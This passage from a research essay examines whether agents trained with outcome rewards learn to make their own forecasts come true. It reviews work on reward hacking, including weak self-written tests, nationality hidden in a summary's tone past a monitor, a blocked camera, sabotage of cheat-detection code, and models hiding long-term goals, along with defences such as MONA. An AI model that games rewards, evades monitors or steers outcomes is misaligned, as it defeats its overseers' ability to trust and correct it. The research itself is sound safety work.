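Another problem arises if the agent forecasts first and acts afterwards. Once it has stated a confidence of zero, it earns exactly 0 whether it succeeds or fails, so an unexpected success gets no more credit than giving up. Raising the reward for success from one point to two would fix this. The agent would then earn 0.24 on average for trying a task with a 20% chance of success, and it would gain a point by succeeding even if it had forecast zero.

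In experiments, RLCR behaved as the theory predicts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3. If the model had learned to give wrong answers on purpose, accuracy should have dropped much further. But each rollout was a single answer, so the model had no long job to abandon halfway.

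### Agents that forecast their own success

Without special training, agents tend to be far too optimistic about their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate those chances before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Forecasts made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the differences were not always significant.

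This optimism affects whether the agent has an incentive to fail. Under a Brier reward alone, an agent that has forecast a 77% chance of success scores 0.54 higher if it succeeds than if it fails. Once training has corrected its forecast to 22%, it scores 0.56 higher if it fails. Better calibration would therefore give the agent an incentive to abandon the task, unless the developer also rewards success.

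In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to choose an action at every step and state the probability that the whole episode would end in success. The main experiment used GRPO in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. The standard version gave equal weight to success and the Brier score, as in RLCR, and added a small reward that kept the stated probabilities away from 0 and 1. Three other versions changed how the update weighted or spread the forecasts.

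The average gap between the agent's confidence and its success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The agent also got better at telling which tasks it was more likely to complete. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

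The agent completed 18.9% to 20.3% of its tasks after this training, compared with 20.1% before, so there is no sign that it learned to fail on purpose. This agrees with the arithmetic when success has as much weight as the Brier score. The result doesn't show what would happen with less weight on success, and each version had only one training run.

Hathidara's credit assignment also protects against one form of steering. Each step's output gets credit for the final result and for the accuracy of the forecast made in that step. If the agent ruins the task at step ten and so makes its step-one forecast come true, the update doesn't credit the action for that forecast's accuracy, whereas a single reward for the whole rollout would. The action can still get credit for making the step-ten forecast more accurate.

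When all six attempts at a task failed, the update could be based only on the forecasts. Hathidara attributes the agent's improved first-step forecasts to groups like these, where every attempt has the same outcome. The training pushed confidence towards failure from the first step, but it did not measurably reduce the agent's success in 120 rounds.

In ALFWorld, the agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would succeed. In TextWorld, another text game, its first forecast in each attempt also began to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, and its success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. All attempts at a task start from the same observation, so the agent may have recognised when its first action, which it writes just before the forecast, was promising. Alternatively, the forecast may have influenced its later actions.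 The formal description of the method favours the first explanation, because it lists earlier actions and the environment's responses as inputs to later steps, but not earlier forecasts.

In a separate offline experiment, Hathidara trained the model on recorded runs whose results were already known, so the model could not influence them. Its confidence still became a better guide to success in three environments, but some of that gain came from recognising how far a run had progressed. In two of the three, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained model.

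In longer tasks, more of the outcome is still undecided midway. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents on long research tasks and found that low confidence partway through doesn't indicate failure if the agent then changes its search direction, which agents often do. Under a Brier reward alone, an agent that forecasts a 10% chance of success scores −0.81 if it then finds a better direction and succeeds, but −0.01 if it abandons the search. RLCR adds one point for success, which raises the first score to 0.19, so changing direction and succeeding scores higher than abandoning the search.

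### Forecasts that no trainer scores

Suppose a company releases a general model trained on thousands of long agent tasks, and a user asks it whether a strike will end by Friday. The concern is that the model might try to influence the strike, even though it has no training incentive to do so because no grader will score its answer and no update will follow.

In agent training, whatever the task, the model states a plan or expects a result, acts until the result appears, and gets a reward. It might learn only how to repair programs and close tickets, or it might learn a more general habit, such as treating a gap between what it said would happen and what has happened as a problem to fix. Habits learned in training can extend beyond the training tasks, as when agents trained on short puzzles go on to solve longer ones. A model with this more general habit could treat its forecast about the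 strike as a goal, particularly if it also had tools such as email.

Models trained as agents may still answer forecasting questions without trying to influence the outcomes. A question without tools or a goal resembles the many texts they have read in which people estimate probabilities without trying to change them, more than it resembles an agent task such as a bug report. Agent training also encourages accurate prediction, because an agent that misjudges the effects of its actions plans badly. And most agent tasks reward the model for completing the task regardless of what it predicted, or whether it made a prediction, so they give it no particular reason to make its predictions come true.

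Research on reward hacking offers the closest evidence on how far such habits spread. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then training it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to those tests, such as by cooperating with malicious requests and trying to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

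Two of their other findings make this weaker evidence about forecasting. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less. They concluded that the spread depends on the model associating cheating with wider misconduct. Repairing a program so that its tests pass has no such association, because the developer asked for it. If habits spread mainly in this way, ordinary agent work would be unlikely to cause steering, but a model that had learned to fail tasks on purpose would be more worrying.

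The team also gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, after which it behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in some agent tasks. This supports the view that different prompts produce different behaviour. The result is reassuring for a model answering a plain question about a strike, but less so for a forecaster with a browser, an email account and several hours to work, because its situation looks like an agent task.

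In a later experiment, from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. Three models discovered the exploit, often after several games, and almost always kept using it after the first time. Two other models never used it. A forecasting agent with a long memory might similarly repeat a successful intervention. But these models repeated the same trick in the same game, with no training in between, so the result doesn't show that a habit carries over from one kind of task to another.

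None of this work tested whether a model, after being asked for the probability of an event, tried to change that event. The evidence makes some transfer from agent training plausible, but it doesn't show that forecasting models steer outcomes, or even that agent training makes steering more likely.

A direct test would compare copies of a model from before and after long agent training. In a simulated company, each copy would forecast whether a support ticket will be closed by the evening and would have the tools to close it. Nobody would score the forecasts. An agent trained to be useful may close the ticket without caring about its forecast, so counting closed tickets would not be enough. The test would focus on cases where the model forecast "no", because a merely helpful agent would still close the ticket, while one that had learned to make its forecasts come true would leave it open.

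## Ways to limit the horizon that training rewards

Developers could remove most incentives to influence outcomes by going back to training on single answers, but then no model could learn a job that takes hours. Several methods keep the long job but stop later results from reinforcing the agent's early actions, even though those actions still affect what happens later.

### How MONA assigns credit

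The best-tested method is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update credits an action with its own reward plus every reward that follows in the episode. Under MONA, the credit for an action has only two parts:

credit = immediate reward + approval

The immediate reward is whatever the environment gives at that step. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, and must judge the action without seeing its results. In most of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues cut each rollout into single steps, make sure each step's reward includes the approval, and run a standard policy gradient as if each step were a complete episode.

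An agent can still learn a long plan this way if the overseer sees the point of each step, but it has no incentive to learn a plan whose payoff appears only in later rewards. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where two or more steps together earn a high reward that no single step could earn. It doesn't help with a single action that fools the overseer, such as flattery.

MONA stops the update from crediting an action for its later results, but it doesn't change which outcomes resolve before the reward or which ones the agent can affect.

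### Easy tests, slanted summaries and a blocked camera

The DeepMind team built three environments where cheating takes more than one step. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code to pass those tests. A second model rates the tests for correctness but isn't told to check whether they cover the problem. The code's score is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' rating counts a tenth as much as the code's score, so under ordinary training an agent could lose the whole rating and still earn more reward overall if easier tests raised its pass rate by more than ten percentage points.

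After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write weak tests that incorrect code could pass. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents scored lower than the ordinary agents on the tests they wrote themselves and higher on hidden tests.

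Filan (2025) questioned this result in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers. Filan argued that if the rating covers only correctness, a trivial test earns as much as a thorough one, so MONA gives the agent no reason to write thorough tests. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also gives thorough tests higher ratings, without being told to, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Both methods used the same rating model, so the difference between them comes from the horizon. But MONA's good result may also depend on an overseer that slightly favors good work.

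The second environment simulates a lender. The model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects the loan seeing only the summary, and a monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers made up the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A decision earns +1 or −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4.

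The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher because it described English applicants in a more doubtful tone and then used that tone to decide. The monitor almost never reacted. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that openly mentioning nationality earned more, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality and so seldom tried doing it openly.

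The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid and uses no language model. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates for agents trained with a common policy-gradient method. The first two rows below confirm the original result, but Heath, an independent researcher, calculated them from data the DeepMind team had released and did not repeat the training.

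| Training | One box, as intended | Camera blocked, scored twice | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 11.9% | 0.0% | about 88%, by subtraction |

Exact approval comes from a policy that already does the task perfectly, and no developer of a real product would have one. Heath replaced that policy with classifiers that learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The resulting agent never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it is unclear whether longer training would produce a competent agent or a cheating one.

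### Experiments that vary the horizon

The published experiment that comes closest to varying the reward window directly also used Camera Dropbox. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents whose actions got credit for rewards one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on up to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agents did the task as intended, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task, and only longer horizons let agents do well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera.

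The team also built a version in which the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. When the camera was harder to block, cheating appeared only at longer horizons. A developer could in principle set the horizon just below the length of the shortest cheat, but would need to know that length.

In another run, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. Since the agent was already cheating, the improvement can't be explained by a lower chance of discovering how to cheat.

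Other comparisons of horizons have had mixed results. Crediting later profits led Tran and Yu's pricing agents to collude. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour from longer conversations, but their training was unstable. Farquhar and colleagues had an inconclusive result in a series of auctions between two agents. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this and earned more while they did, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did.

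Kim and colleagues controlled the number of actions most carefully, but they measured task success and training stability, not reward hacking. No one appears to have trained a language model at many horizon lengths on one long task and published how often it manipulates the result.

### An overseer who judges by results

Approval keeps later outcomes out of the reward only if the overseer doesn't use those outcomes to decide what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a frozen model finish each application and using the reward for its decision as the approval. The agent again learned to cheat by writing summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, even though each update still optimized only one step ahead.

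The paper ranks sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who approves an action only if it would help them finish the job themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, and the main experiments imitate this kind. Stronger predictors, such as a prediction market, come next, followed by simulations of the rest of the task. The last source is the real outcome, and using it makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

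A prediction market could lead an overseer to approve a cheat. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. Filan says the danger arises when an overseer foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the reward won't approve the setup for the cheat, and one who understands the cheat will object to it. Lindner thinks a person who imagines the future step by step would rarely predict the reward without seeing the cheat, but he agrees that a market could.

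Judging actions by foresight conflicts with the simulated hindsight in *RLHS*. Simulated hindsight may reduce flattery in single answers, but it also gives the agent a reason to set up futures that look good. Farquhar and colleagues think foresight will be safer for very capable systems, with other methods used to reduce flattery.

Under strict MONA, the overseer would have to grade a forecast on how reasonable it looked when the agent wrote it, because the event being forecast is a later outcome. A model trained this way could learn the overseer's mistakes about probability, with no training signal from actual events to correct them.

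A developer could compromise by scoring only the words of the forecast against the real outcome and scoring the agent's actions by approval. An agent that forecasts a 5% chance of passing and then breaks the program would get no credit for breaking it. Hathidara's step-by-step credit already works partly like this. The compromise wouldn't stop training from favouring forecasts that change events when someone reads them.

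### A predictor trained on a fixed dataset

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns about the world without being rewarded for changing it. Its core, the Scientist AI Predictor, takes a question and estimates the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of the answer given a fixed dataset and a set of starting assumptions.

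The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which every update depends only on the dataset and the starting assumptions, never on what happened after someone used a prediction. This also means a developer can't choose between saved versions of the model by how well their deployed forecasts turned out. As with training on resolved questions, the Predictor can't improve its score by changing an event. It may still predict the effects of its own answers, as long as those effects don't influence its training.

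The dataset also separates facts from claims. Measurements and proofs count as facts. If a newspaper prints that a bridge is unsafe, the dataset records only that the newspaper made this claim on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge is safe. Bengio and colleagues hope the model will learn to explain why people write what they write, instead of imitating writers who have their own goals.

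#### What the theorem covers

A safety filter called the Guardrail withholds answers that look too risky according to the Predictor's own estimate of the harm they could cause. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of some serious harm above a set threshold even with the Guardrail in place.

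The proof groups all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To illustrate with invented numbers, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

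The inequality is only as useful as the estimates of C and R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the same danger across many questions. They argue that C is small because nothing in training searches for those errors. Consequence-invariance makes a small C plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since training could favour dangerous Predictors through an accidental correlation. The argument also requires that nobody has slanted the starting assumptions or the data towards harmful outcomes.

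The theorem doesn't cover harm from a single bad forecast, honest errors caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, or interacting Predictors. It also measures danger by the ideal probabilities given the dataset, so it can miss hazards that the data don't reveal.

Much of the system has not been built. The paper lists requirements for the software that would turn raw text into facts and claims, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Experiments would also need to test the paper's assumption that a model trained largely on claims will learn to answer factual questions in areas where it has seen few established facts.

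#### Forecasts that affect their events

Some forecasts would still change events once published. Suppose publishing a 90% chance that a bank will fail starts a run that makes failure 90% likely, while publishing a 2% chance keeps depositors calm and the risk at 2%. Either forecast would be accurate if published. In the proposed design, ordinary code around the Predictor chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit, but the system still helps determine whether the bank fails.

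Developers may also record the consequences of deployed predictions and add them to a larger dataset for training a later Predictor. Training wouldn't reward the later model for those consequences, but the model could learn from events that its predecessor had shaped. For example, a bank might train its second model on defaults that the first one helped to cause.

### Cheaper ways to shorten the horizon

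#### Discounting later rewards

Many reinforcement-learning programs multiply a reward that arrives k turns later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about 35% of its value, and one 50 turns away for about 0.5%. A low discount factor weakens the incentive for long schemes, but also for useful work whose reward comes late.

Discounting also does little to stop an agent from influencing the outcome at the last minute. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, a coding agent that breaks the program one turn before the tests run loses only 10% of the gain. And because a Brier reward is never positive, discounting gives the agent a reason to delay the test. An agent that expects to score −0.25 can raise its discounted score to about −0.09 by postponing the test for ten turns.

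A smaller discount factor doesn't always produce more cautious behaviour. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can take 10 points now, or take a path that gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 would therefore make the agent choose the path that ends in a loss. Strict cut-offs can have the same problem. In an example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

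Both methods measure the horizon in turns rather than hours, so a one-turn horizon can cover a whole day if the agent can run a command that waits until tomorrow.

#### Ending the reward before users respond

A trainer can set the reward as soon as the agent sends its message. The agent then gets no reward for its effect on the actual reader, but the trainer never learns whether the agent's advice worked or its code lasted.

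Users can still influence training through a grader that predicts their reactions. Meta's chatbot learned to repeat goodbyes this way, even though no user responded during training. Han and colleagues at Meta found that giving predicted hearts less weight kept this under control. At the moderate setting, 2.0% of messages contained "bye", but the chatbot didn't keep repeating it. If a developer regularly retrained the grader on reactions to the newest chatbot, the chatbot's effects on users would feed into later rewards.

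#### Removing write access

An agent with read-only access, such as a forecaster in FutureWorld, can't change much. A forecaster loses little from this restriction except the chance to learn from experiments, but a coding agent can't do its job without write access.

Taking away an agent's tools after it makes a forecast doesn't stop it from influencing the outcome, because it can do the damage first and then predict failure. A read-only model can also influence the outcome, because people can act on what it writes.

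#### Separate weights for prediction and action

A developer can train one model to act and another to forecast, and use the accuracy reward to update only the forecaster. That reward then doesn't train the agent to make forecasts come true. This requires a second model, and the agent loses whatever it would have learned from practising prediction. The forecaster may also have less information about what the agent will do.

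If the agent reads the forecasts, the forecaster can influence events through the agent. Forecasting a 5% chance of success might persuade the agent to give up, and a policy gradient would then reinforce the pessimistic forecast for being accurate. Hiding forecasts from the agent during training prevents this, but the developer then can't train the agent to use them. Choosing the pair of models with the best combined score would also reintroduce the reward for influence, through the outer loop described earlier.

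### Goals that extend past the trained horizon

Even a perfect limit on the period over which training gives credit doesn't determine what goals a model will learn. Carlsmith argues that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes for each maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, including after the five minutes are up.

Training discourages a long-term goal when pursuing it lowers the model's reward. For example, a model given five minutes to work on a maths problem scores badly if it spends them writing a letter that urges future mathematicians to solve it. Developers can deliberately add tests of this kind, such as offering the model fewer coins now in return for more after the episode, and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith expects this to work better before a model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might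 hide its long-term goal by refusing the offer.

Carlsmith is also unsure how models will represent time. A model might learn that it has 100 clicks to finish a task without learning how many hours those clicks take. He thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because nothing in the model's units corresponds to the moment when the trainer finalizes the reward.

### Competing with agents trained on outcomes

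Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to score lower on measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. Their example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, so a human overseer probably wouldn't have approved of it. Silver and Sutton make the same point when they object to rewards based on a judge's expectations.

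Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure about the example. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and he thinks a top player might have rated it highly. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a model that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far the program surpasses that level. The disagreement now rests mostly on intuition, and this experiment would provide a measurement.

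The case for MONA is that people can often recognise a good idea they couldn't have had themselves. Lindner gives research proposals as an example. He thinks agents trained this way could become much better researchers than their overseers, though he doesn't claim they would match the best that outcome training could achieve. *MONA* includes a proof that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward the expert would go on to earn. But few developers could calculate this approval, and Heath's attempt to learn it produced an agent that mostly failed.

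Approval also requires more judgements as the job gets longer. Eight rollouts of 100 turns need 800 judgements, whereas outcome training needs eight final scores. MONA's experiments with language models had only two steps. However, Kim and colleagues found that long horizons make training unstable, which suggests that shorter ones could sometimes improve performance.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

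MONA had an advantage in the programming and loan tasks because the researchers had deliberately made the rewards faulty. When outcomes reliably measure success, as when code has to pass thorough hidden tests, an agent trained on outcomes can learn good solutions that no overseer would have approved in advance, and MONA would probably do worse. Forecasting also has reliable outcomes, but a forecaster can learn from past events, which it cannot change. Limiting the horizon should therefore harm performance much less for a pure forecaster than for an agent that has to act.
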